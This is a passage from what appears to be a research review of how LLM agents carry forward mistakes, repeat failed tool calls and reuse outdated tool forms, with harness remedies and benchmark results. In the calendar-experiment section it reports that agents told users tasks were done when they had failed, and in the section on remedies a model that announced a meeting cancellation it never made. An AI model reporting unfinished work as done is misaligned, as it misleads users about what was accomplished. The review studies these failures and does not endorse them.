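A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Fourteen runs had enough records left to judge its effect. The count stayed correct to the end in four of them, recovered for a while in five, and never recovered in the other five. Reminders of the task's rules did not help. When Serval repeated the rules before each record, all eight runs on the main machine for that test made a duplicate error within the first 25 records.

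These results weaken any argument based only on a rising error rate, because the late steps may be harder, the agent may have more to confuse, or it may be carrying one old mistake forward. They don't overturn the planted-error experiment, because Serval didn't vary the share of errors in the history. The study also covers only one small model family, without thinking, and the count may have stayed accurate where the running sum failed because adding 1 is easier than keeping a sum.

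The running-sum experiment is a reason not to make the agent keep its own tally in the plan-change job. The harness runs every call, so it can count the finished customers and give the model the exact number at each step.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or from models that answer without reasoning. Studies from 2026 on stronger models find that errors in the input still hurt performance, but the studies test something slightly different.

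*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems where the input included a wrong solution, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on geometry problems and 40% on coding problems. In smaller open models, it fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. A model in these tests can fail by repeating the earlier wrong answer, because the question is the same. Copying an old answer would rarely be the mistake in the running sum, where every turn has a new answer.

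Reasoning models are not immune to this either. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave them one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. These are the average percentages of problems solved across four sets of competition math:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 94 |
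| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 21 |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family in which thinking removed self-conditioning, yet it lost 16 points here, probably because Cheng and colleagues' drafts contained a whole line of argument about the problem at hand. The running-sum history contained only numbers, which the model could ignore. In a separate number puzzle, the models' solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

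The two strongest models lost only two or three points on average, and in some of the contests they lost nothing. Differences that small are uncertain with just 60 problems. Stronger models have since appeared, and the trend in the table suggests that they would lose little on problems like these. But the drafts came from other models, and none of the models was working through a long task.

Old errors do persist in longer agent work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis over many turns. Depending on the model, between 52% and 69% of failures came from mishandling the history rather than from faults in coding or planning, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from an earlier wrong result. The same thing happened to Serval's counter, and it can happen without the agent becoming more error-prone.

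None of these studies inserts a growing share of errors into a long run of different steps and then tests a frontier model on the next step, so it is still unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 self-condition in Sinha and colleagues' sense.

### Time horizons in human hours

Models clearly complete more work than they used to. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues had models add up the values of many words within a single turn and measured the longest list they got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models also do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks for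 such work, while GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling on four.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures horizons in human time instead of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

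The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

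An agent can also have a long time horizon without a tiny error rate. In the formula, the first mistake ends the task, but a coding agent can run its program, see that it fails and fix it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. An agent with a horizon of many hours might still make a cluster of errors after the first one, if it caught them before the task ended.

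That ability depends on the agent finding out that something is wrong. In the plan-change job, the database returns "ok" when the agent upgrades customer 38, just as it does for eligible customers, so the response doesn't reveal the error.

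## Repeating a call that has just failed

Unlike the database in the plan-change job, many tools reject a bad call and explain why. Gumaan found that very small models were often more likely to repeat a call when the call and its error message were in their input, although this information should make them less likely to repeat it.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan compares how likely a model is to write a particular failing call before the attempt and after the failure is in the transcript. He calls the difference the corrective gain:

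$$G = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{error}}$$

Here $L_{\text{before}}$ is the log probability that the model writes the failing call when it has not yet tried it, and $L_{\text{error}}$ is the same quantity once the call and its error message are in the input. Both are in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. $G$ is positive if the record of the failure works as a warning and negative if it makes the model more likely to repeat the call.

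The record could affect the model in two ways. It puts the text of the call into the input, where the model can copy it, and it also reports that the call failed. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message, "Call recorded.", and measured the log-probability again, written $L_{\text{neutral}}$ below:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = L_{\text{neutral}} - L_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = L_{\text{error}} - L_{\text{neutral}}$$

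The two terms add up to $-G$. Suppose an agent has to look up a colleague and writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the tool's argument is called `name`. The starting value in this table is invented, and the changes are the averages for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model and the one with the largest effect:

| What the model has read | Log-probability of the failed call | Probability |
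|---|---|---|
| The request, with no attempt yet | −25.00 | about 1 in 70 billion |
| The request, the call and "Call recorded." | −3.31 | about 4% |
| The request, the call and the error message | −1.08 | about 34% |

The copying term is 21.69 and the meaning term is 2.23, so $G$ is −23.92. Nearly all of the increase in the probability of repeating the call comes from having the call in the input. The error message should have lowered that probability, but raised it a little further.

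### What small models did

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. He also tested three of them on repairing short Python programs, where the error messages came from Python itself. He made the failing calls by breaking correct ones in fixed ways, such as misspelling a tool's name or leaving out an argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

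$G$ was negative for every model in both settings. In the office it averaged −17.38 nats, or −1.03 per token of the call, and the figure per token was about the same for programs. The record therefore made each token about 2.8 times as likely on average. (Gumaan describes this as 2.8 times the odds, but it is strictly a ratio of probabilities.)

Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly less likely for programs and slightly more likely for tool calls, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. The copying term was about as large when Gumaan padded the neutral message to the length of the error, so the extra length of the transcript is not a good explanation.

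After the failed attempt, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones) rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, the models would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with 0% before the attempt. The three SmolLM2 models repeated between 27% and 43% of the calls, while the other three repeated at most 3%.

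The record of the failed call raised that call's log-probability by about 13 nats more than the correct call's. The correct call also became more likely, by 4.30 nats, perhaps because it usually shares most of its text with the failed call and copying might raise the probability of anything similar.

Rewording the error made no measurable difference to how likely the model was to repeat the call, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. But another repeat became 0.71 nats more likely when the error message quoted the failed call, and 3.33 nats more likely when the same call had failed twice instead of once. Repetition in plain text reinforces itself in much the same way.

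Some evidence suggests that the content of the feedback matters more than whether the failed attempt is in the prompt. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small code models did worse when the prompt contained their failed program, but adding facts from running the program made up for the loss. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the failed program from that of a longer prompt.

### Four remedies

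If the text of the call causes the problem, a harness could hide that text or stop the model from writing it again. Gumaan compared four remedies:

- **Describing the failure.** The harness replaces the call and its error with a short note, for example that attempt 1 at `find_contact` failed because of an unrecognized argument name.
- **Banning the call.** The transcript stays the same, but the program that picks tokens blocks the last token that would complete a failed call. It can't block the first token, because the correct call often begins the same way.
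- **Instructing the model.** The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
- **Deleting the attempt.** The harness removes the failed call and the error, and the model tries again.

When Gumaan measured probabilities, the description removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from the explanation. The instruction made no measurable difference.

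He then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. This time the model made its own mistakes:

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
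| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletion | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deletion did worst because it restored the input that had produced the mistake. Under greedy decoding, a model always gives the same output for the same input, so it kept writing the same call and the harness kept deleting it until the steps ran out. With sampling, the result would probably be less extreme because the model would sometimes choose another call by chance. Gumaan concludes that the input has to change after a failure, and that adding only the failed call is not enough.

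The ban reduced repetition but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In one run with the standard record, the model tried to write the number 54.6806 to a file, but the harness couldn't parse the call, and the model repeated it until the run ended. With the ban, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The new call wasn't an exact repeat, but it still failed.

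The instruction was the only remedy that raised the number of successful tasks, from 10 to 14. Its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so it may have helped for another reason. Repetition was only part of this model's difficulty, since in 18% of its actions it wrote ordinary prose instead of a tool call. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

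### The model's own mistakes

Gumaan supplied the failing calls in the probability tests, and the models were unlikely to make most of them, whereas a working agent's failed calls are usually ones it was likely to make. Gumaan (2026) studied this difference in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, using eight small models that played Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello.

For failing moves that he had constructed, the record again made repetition more likely on average, but the effect varied more across models. Four of the eight models showed a clear effect, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move. For mistakes that the models themselves ranked highly, the record made repetition less likely on average.

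The table shows how often greedy decoding would produce the failed move, depending on how probable the move was before the attempt:

| Probability before the attempt | No record | Standard record | Description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

The record seems to make the probabilities of all failed moves more similar, raising low ones and lowering high ones. Any change to the input could weaken the link between a move's earlier and later probability, but a description weakened it much less than the standard record did.

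For a mistake that the model is very likely to make, showing the failed move works better than describing it, and both work better than deleting it. In the office runs, deleting it also worked worst, but the description led to fewer repeats than the standard record. With 24 tasks, that difference could be chance.

Two of the models also played whole games. Deletion again led to the most repetition, with 94% of failed moves exactly repeating an earlier failure, compared with 72% for the standard record. A ban cut exact repeats to 3%, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

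### From small models to large ones

Two results suggest that models larger than the ones Gumaan tested would copy less. Within each family in the office experiment, larger models showed a smaller effect. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects it as a prediction. The larger model in Schmied and colleagues' button game was also less biased toward frequent choices.

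The effect also depends on training. In the games study, Gumaan tested publicly released versions of OLMo 2 1B from several stages of its training. The effect was present before the model had learned to follow instructions. Most of it disappeared after direct preference optimization, the training on pairs of better and worse answers that Wan and colleagues also used. Commercial models generally go through some form of preference training, so they may respond to a failed call quite differently from the smallest models here.

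Larger models still repeat failed calls, as Gemini-3-Flash did in the earlier example. But a large model might do so because it hasn't learned an alternative, and Gumaan's experiments can't show whether copying contributes. An experimenter could test this by sampling a large model's next call many times with the failed call left in the context, replaced by a description, or deleted.

### Should the harness keep errors visible?

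Ji advises developers to leave failed calls in the transcript because "Erasing failure removes evidence." He says a model that sees a failed action and its error message becomes less likely to try similar actions, but he bases this on his experience with Manus and gives no measurements. The games results support his claim for mistakes a model was likely to make and contradict it for unlikely ones.

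His own warning about repeated patterns limits this advice, because five identical failed calls are a pattern as well as evidence. A harness could keep the first failed call and replace the others with a count, though none of these experiments tested that.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues for clearing the transcript before a retry. He models an agent that makes errors at one rate on its first attempt and at a higher rate once a failed attempt is in its input. If the chance of success is $p_0$ on the first attempt and $p_1$ on later ones, the chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

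$$P_K = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the actual 81.2%, $p_1$, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure, has to be only 11.3%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that a failed attempt makes an error at each step of a retry 7.1 times as likely.

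This is weak evidence that old failures cause new ones. Yang chose $p_1$ to match the one result he was explaining, so a close fit was guaranteed. A simpler explanation is that the problems left after a first attempt are the hard ones. His figures for agents that started afresh each time, with no old failures in their input, support this explanation. One of them solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would give 86.7%.

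Wang, An and colleagues (2026) make a better case for deletion in *The Cost of Failure*. They paused Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks, edited its history, and let it continue from the same situation with the same number of steps left. Adding one to three failed actions and their error messages lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral additions of the same length also lowered it, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less, so the failures did some harm beyond adding text.

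Wang and colleagues also removed naturally occurring failures. Removing one raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The two sets of results came from different histories, so the second removal may not have helped so much more than the first. Deletion also shortened the input, which could explain part of the gain.

These agents used greedy decoding too, so the decoding method can't explain why deletion helped here and hurt in Gumaan's office. The way the researchers deleted failures may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues edited the history once. If the agent had taken other steps after the failure, the edited history still differed from the one that had led to the failure. Gumaan's harness removed every failure as soon as it occurred, so his agent kept returning to the same input.

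Deletion has a further problem when the mistake has changed something outside the transcript. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They had both models continue a planning task from 319 saved points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, and measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

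A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the grid. Much of the note's benefit came from supplying the answer. In a follow-up, a note that identified the mistake but didn't give the right value had no clear effect, so these results only weakly support keeping errors visible.

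Their second experiment used everyday apps with a database. At one point in each task, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a write had really taken effect and, separately, whether the transcript reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models then completed:

| Transcript reports | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
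| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the transcript matched the database. When the write had added a row but the transcript showed a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the transcript correctly showed success. The failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the second write. Repeating the write was a sensible response to a false record, so it can be explained without assuming that the model was copying its earlier call.

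Something similar could happen in the plan-change job if the database stores an update but the connection drops before the database can confirm it. The transcript would show a failed call even though the update was stored. Repeating the call would do no harm if it only sets a customer to "standard", but a call that charges the customer would charge them twice.

Clearing the transcript also leaves any wrong edits in the agent's files. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), agents given a fresh transcript partway through their work succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 when the transcript was kept. There were too few successes to tell whether clearing hurt, but it showed no sign of helping.

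How much of a failed call to keep in the transcript probably depends on what the call did. If it changed nothing, the harness can shorten the record as long as the record still shows that the attempt failed. If the call changed something, or might have, the transcript needs to show that, because the agent has to repair or check the result.

### When false observations helped

An agent can also get stuck when its observations are accurate. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave a robot arm a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It has four moving parts, each with two positions, and whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others. OpenAI's o1 chose which part to move and had to discover the rules by trial and error, with at most 20 moves.

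The model received color images, images with depth information, or an exact description of every part's position. It solved 8 of the 10 trials in each condition, but reached that level after 11 moves with color images and 15 with the exact description. Yet it misjudged the result of a move in about 22% of steps with color images, compared with 5% with the description.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misjudgments were helping. They tested this in a simulation where GPT-4o received exact descriptions, except that the reported outcome of its latest move was sometimes reversed. They ran 30 trials at each of seven reversal rates, from 0% to 60%. With no outcomes reversed, the model solved 23.3% of trials. With 40% reversed, it solved about 2.85 times as many, or roughly two-thirds. At higher rates, its success rate fell again.

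Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when the same sequence of three or more moves appeared at least twice in a trial. Without noise, about 80% of trials contained a loop, and the figure was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level. More loops were associated with less success, with a correlation of −0.69.

They suggest that accurate reports can keep a loop going. When a part won't move, the model receives the same positions as before, and nothing new prompts it to try another part. A false report changes the input and may break the loop. This resembles Gumaan's explanation for deletion, where the agent also kept choosing from an unchanged situation. But the lockbox agent's input also included its earlier moves, so it was never exactly the same.

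Success may also reduce loops, because a successful trial ends early and leaves fewer moves in which a loop could appear. Noise may have made the moves more random, which can work well in a puzzle with only four parts. If half of all reports are false, they carry no information, and if 40% are false, they carry very little. Comparing GPT-4o with a player that moved parts at random would show whether accurate feedback had helped it at all.

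The robot results are even less certain. With 10 trials per condition, a difference of four moves could be due to chance, and the images may have contained useful clues about how the parts fit together. The robot and the simulation also used different models, both now old. Zenkri and Brock present loops only as a possible mechanism.

False observations would be a poor remedy in the plan-change job, because a reversed hold flag would cause a wrong update. A harness could instead change the input harmlessly, for example by varying its format as Ji suggests, but the lockbox experiment didn't test whether that would break a loop.

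## Reusing a call that worked before the tool changed

An agent may also repeat a call because it worked last time. This is usually sensible, but tools change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

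A call to a withdrawn tool normally produces an error, but a call in an outdated form may not. Xu and colleagues cite a test of five production services in which four ignored an unrecognized field without reporting a problem. Even current interfaces can be inconsistent. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

### The calendar experiment

In Xu and colleagues' calendar example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept writing "attendees" after the field's name changed to "guests". The calendar ignored the unknown field and returned the same "accepted" response as before, with no sign that the stored event had no participants. The agent reported success. When the same model had not done the earlier task, it correctly used "guests".

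The agent could have searched the current documentation before the call or read the stored event afterwards. It did neither.

The full experiment used small simulated services, each in two versions that differed in one detail:

| What changed | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | attendees | guests |
| Structure | end time | duration in minutes |
| Allowed values | "urgent" to "low" | "p0" to "p3" |
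| Direction of priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest |
| Weekday numbers | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday |
| Month numbers | 1 is January | 0 is January |
| Unit of duration | minutes | seconds |

The first three changes can appear in the tool definition. In the other four, the definition stays the same but the meaning of a number changes.

An agent's experience was valid if its earlier task ran on the same version as the final task, and out of date if it ran on the other version. A third group had no earlier task. Only successful attempts at the earlier task counted. The experiment tested each change in both directions, so a model's bias toward one version couldn't explain the result. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash.

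The table gives the percentage of final tasks in which the stored result matched the request:

| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete; new field or value also in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Complete; new field or value only in the documentation | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Complete; a number changes meaning | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Incomplete; a number changes meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |

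The first row has the clearest autopilot errors. The agent had the correct field name in its input, and agents without experience always succeeded, so neither missing information nor lack of ability explains the failures. The length of the history is also a poor explanation, since agents with valid experience had equally long histories.

In the second and third rows, the agent had to search the documentation to learn of the change. These are autopilot errors only if it had reason to search, but it had little, because its earlier call had succeeded and the tool definition looked the same.

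In the last row, the earlier request included the number's meaning, for example that priority 4 was the highest, but neither the final request nor the documentation did. Agents without experience had to guess, and their first attempt was right about half the time, as one would expect with two possible meanings. Agents with out-of-date experience always tried the old meaning first, which was wrong, so they succeeded only if they checked the result and corrected it. The fall from 63% to 23% therefore shows how much outdated information can hurt performance, but it isn't evidence of poor judgment before the write, because the user had told the agent what the number meant and nothing it could have read by then contradicted this.

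### Why the agents didn't notice

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where a number had changed meaning. Agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs. Skipping the search saves work when the tool hasn't changed. With incomplete documentation, agents with valid experience needed 3.1 model calls per task, compared with 5.1 for agents without experience. But agents with out-of-date experience skipped the search just as readily as those with valid experience.

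The agents seem to have copied the old usage from their own previous calls. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks involving the field-name or structure change, the agent had not looked anything up, so the conversation contained no old documentation to copy. In 61% of those runs, the agent's first write still used the old field.

Some agents explained why they weren't checking. MiniMax-M3 wrote that it knew from an earlier request that "urgent" was the top priority. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed the duration field and included the field anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, but the error in that run wasn't simply a failure to read the definition.

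Nearly all the failures ended with a false report. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. Xu and colleagues identified these reports by keywords, so the exact counts could be slightly off. The agents had received an "accepted" response, so the reports were careless rather than deceptive.

The models differed mainly in whether they looked at the result. These are percentages of runs with out-of-date experience, complete documentation and tool definitions that specified each field's type:

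| Model | Used the old form first | Read the result back | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80 | 53 | 70 |
| Inkling | 64 | 0 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61 | 0 | 35 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 92 | 23 | 25 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Qwen3.8-Flash reused the old form more often than three of the other models, but it read back every write and corrected its errors. Across all six models, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that used it without reading back failed. A test that scored only the final result would not reveal Qwen's tendency to reuse the old form.

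### One earlier task or ten

If repetition strengthens the pattern, the change should be harder to notice after more tasks. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. Documentation searches fell from 4% of runs to none.

Ten tasks also make the input longer, which might make it harder for an agent to notice that a tool's definition has changed. Agents with valid experience still succeeded 97–100% of the time despite the extra length, but they could do so by copying their last call, without noticing the definition. To rule out an effect of length, an experimenter could replace nine of the ten earlier tasks with unrelated work of the same length.

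A single successful call before the tool changed lowered success afterward by 54 percentage points compared with valid experience, and the next nine lowered it by only about 20 more. An agent can therefore make this error without a long run of similar steps. In the plan-change job, if the update tool renamed its "plan" field after customer 1, the agent might already be likely to use the old name for customer 2.

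### Notes instead of a transcript

Many agents use notes to carry experience from one session to the next. Xu and colleagues tested this with final requests that depended on the earlier task, such as inviting "my review panel" after the user had said who was on it. The agent had access to its earlier experience in one of four forms: the conversation itself, a memory file it had written, the three most relevant entries from that file, or a skill (a reusable script it had written and run) with a note. Without any of these, agents succeeded in at most 10% of tasks.

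| Form of experience | Success, valid (%) | Success, out of date (%) | Old form used first, out of date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| Memory file | 99 | 72 | 37 |
| Retrieved notes | 96 | 76 | 27 |
| Skill and note | 91 | 61 | 71 |

The agents almost always remembered the right people or other details, and their errors were in how they called the tool. They used the old form of the call less often when working from memory files or retrieved notes than from the conversation. This may be because some of the files and notes didn't record the old field or value, and because agents working from them searched the documentation more often, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. The skill, which stored the old call as code, led agents to use the old form almost as often as the conversation did.

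Xu and colleagues relate their results to what Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call experience-following in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. When a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. In that paper, an agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 13% of the time when it stored every past attempt and 39% when it stored only the correct ones. Storing only correct attempts wouldn't have helped with the changed tools, because every stored call had been correct when the agent made it.

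A summary of past work isn't always safer for an agent to reuse than the full record. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents either a full record or a summary of work on an earlier version of a simulated service. Most models then made fewer tool calls but succeeded no more often, and some did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record and got worse with the summary, while DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both.

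In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on altered servers from 6.24 to 6.71 out of 10. That test didn't isolate memories from before the change, so it doesn't contradict the calendar results. Without the module, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 on the original servers to 6.24 on the altered ones, although it began each task with no earlier calls to reuse. Some changes therefore make tools harder to use even for a model new to them, so a drop in performance after an update isn't by itself evidence of habit.

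### When the old tool visibly fails

The calendar experiment is well controlled, but its services are synthetic, its tasks are short and each change affects a single detail. Real updates often change several things at once, and some cause errors that would alert the agent. The harness was a minimal loop with no planning or checking steps of its own, and the six models tested don't include the strongest available in late 2026.

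Two other tests include stronger models and give the agent signs that something has changed. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card-sorting test that Norman and Shallice discuss, in which the rule changes partway through. An agent scheduled meetings for 90 turns using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure. The first group worked until turn 15, and then the second group worked instead.

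After turn 40, Ye continued each session in several ways from the same saved state. In one, the second group kept working. In another, the third group took over, although it had never worked before. The table gives the percentage of the next 25 turns in which the agent didn't call the working group at all:

| Model | No change | Third group takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 34 |
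| MiMo-V2.5 | 0 | 39 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 19 | 57 |

All four models did worse after the change, but not all of them because they kept reusing the group that had worked before. DeepSeek and Gemini had settled on the second group in most of their 16 runs, and in those runs they nearly always went back to it when they missed the new one. MiMo had settled on it in only two runs, so it mostly had trouble finding a reliable group in the first place.

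GPT-5.5 kept calling several groups in the same turn, which usually included the one that worked. This hurt it on Ye's main score,

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share of calls that went to the working group after change $k$. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 when the third group took over, yet it completed 87% of the turns after that change. A low score can therefore mean that an agent is hedging.

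In one DeepSeek run, the agent was still using the first group at turn 41, long after it had stopped working. It noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the invitation. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. Having a plausible time from another tool may have made it easier to ignore the failures. A clearer error message describing the tool as temporarily unavailable made little difference in a few further runs with DeepSeek and GPT-5.5. An instruction to switch groups after a failure sharply raised both models' scores, so they were able to adapt, but it barely helped the other two models.

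*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", and the agents had to find out by trial what each one did. Between tasks, seven of the tools swapped names. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using one name to search for files, and after the swap, calls to that name returned empty results. The agent kept calling it with slightly different search terms, suggesting at one point that the file might have a numeric suffix.

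This model called outdated names an average of 3.67 times per task, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Toh and colleagues treat these calls as a measure of "belief inertia", but some are unavoidable. A task needs four tools and a quarter of the names have changed, so on average one of the four has a new name, and the agent can find this out only by trying the old one.

The stronger models recovered from the swaps. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 of its five-task episodes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18. But Gemini needed 152 actions per successful episode, up from 81 without swaps. It could have used its old knowledge to find a moved tool in fewer actions. If an agent calls the old name of tool F and gets tool G instead, it can try G's old name next and continue in the same way until it reaches F. This takes at most six extra calls if the agent's list of names was up to date before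 the swap. Gemini took the next step in this chain 11.0% of the time, hardly more than the 10.8% expected if it had picked a known name at random. It had trouble using what it already knew, which is almost the opposite of relying on it too much.

In all three experiments, at least some models kept choosing a tool or a form of call that had stopped working. The experiments differed in what the agent could observe afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered when the wrong tool returned a response, but an agent can't detect a silent change unless it checks the stored result. It is not known whether the strongest models would check without being told to.

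### Capture error, mental set or mistake

Xu and colleagues compare the behavior they found to the mental set in Luchins's water-jar experiment, but they do not claim that the two share a mechanism. The behavior is fairly similar in that a method that has been working prevents the use of a better one, while those without the earlier practice do well.

GLM-5.3-Flash noticed the new definition but chose the old field, "attendees", on the grounds that it had worked before. If that was its real reason, this was a mistake in Norman's sense, because the agent did what it intended but the plan was wrong. Writing "attendees" also looks like a capture error, since the old and new calls are almost identical up to the field name, but capture errors are unintended. An agent that uses an outdated meaning because the user once gave it is also making a mistake in Norman's sense.

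An earlier attempt to find mental set in language models was inconclusive. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on sums that have a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The models got these sums either on their own or after sums without a shortcut. Starting with the sums without a shortcut didn't change the number of steps in the models' correct solutions. When the models instead practised on sums with the shortcut and then got sums where it no longer works, they solved at least as many of these as they did without the practice. With only six problems per condition, the test could easily have missed an effect.

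## How often agents repeat themselves in benchmarks

Most experiments so far have put agents in situations designed to bring out a particular error. Benchmark logs come from ordinary test tasks, so they give a better idea of how often agents repeat themselves. Reported frequencies range from almost never to nearly every run. The models and tasks differ a great deal, and researchers count different things.

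### Two ways of counting

Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop if its call and observation both exactly match those of an earlier step. Their loop rate is the share of runs that contain at least one loop.

*TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agents, tracks the state of the environment instead. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to the state it started from, without passing through any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. The loop ratio is the share of actions that belong to an exact repeat of the cycle just before:

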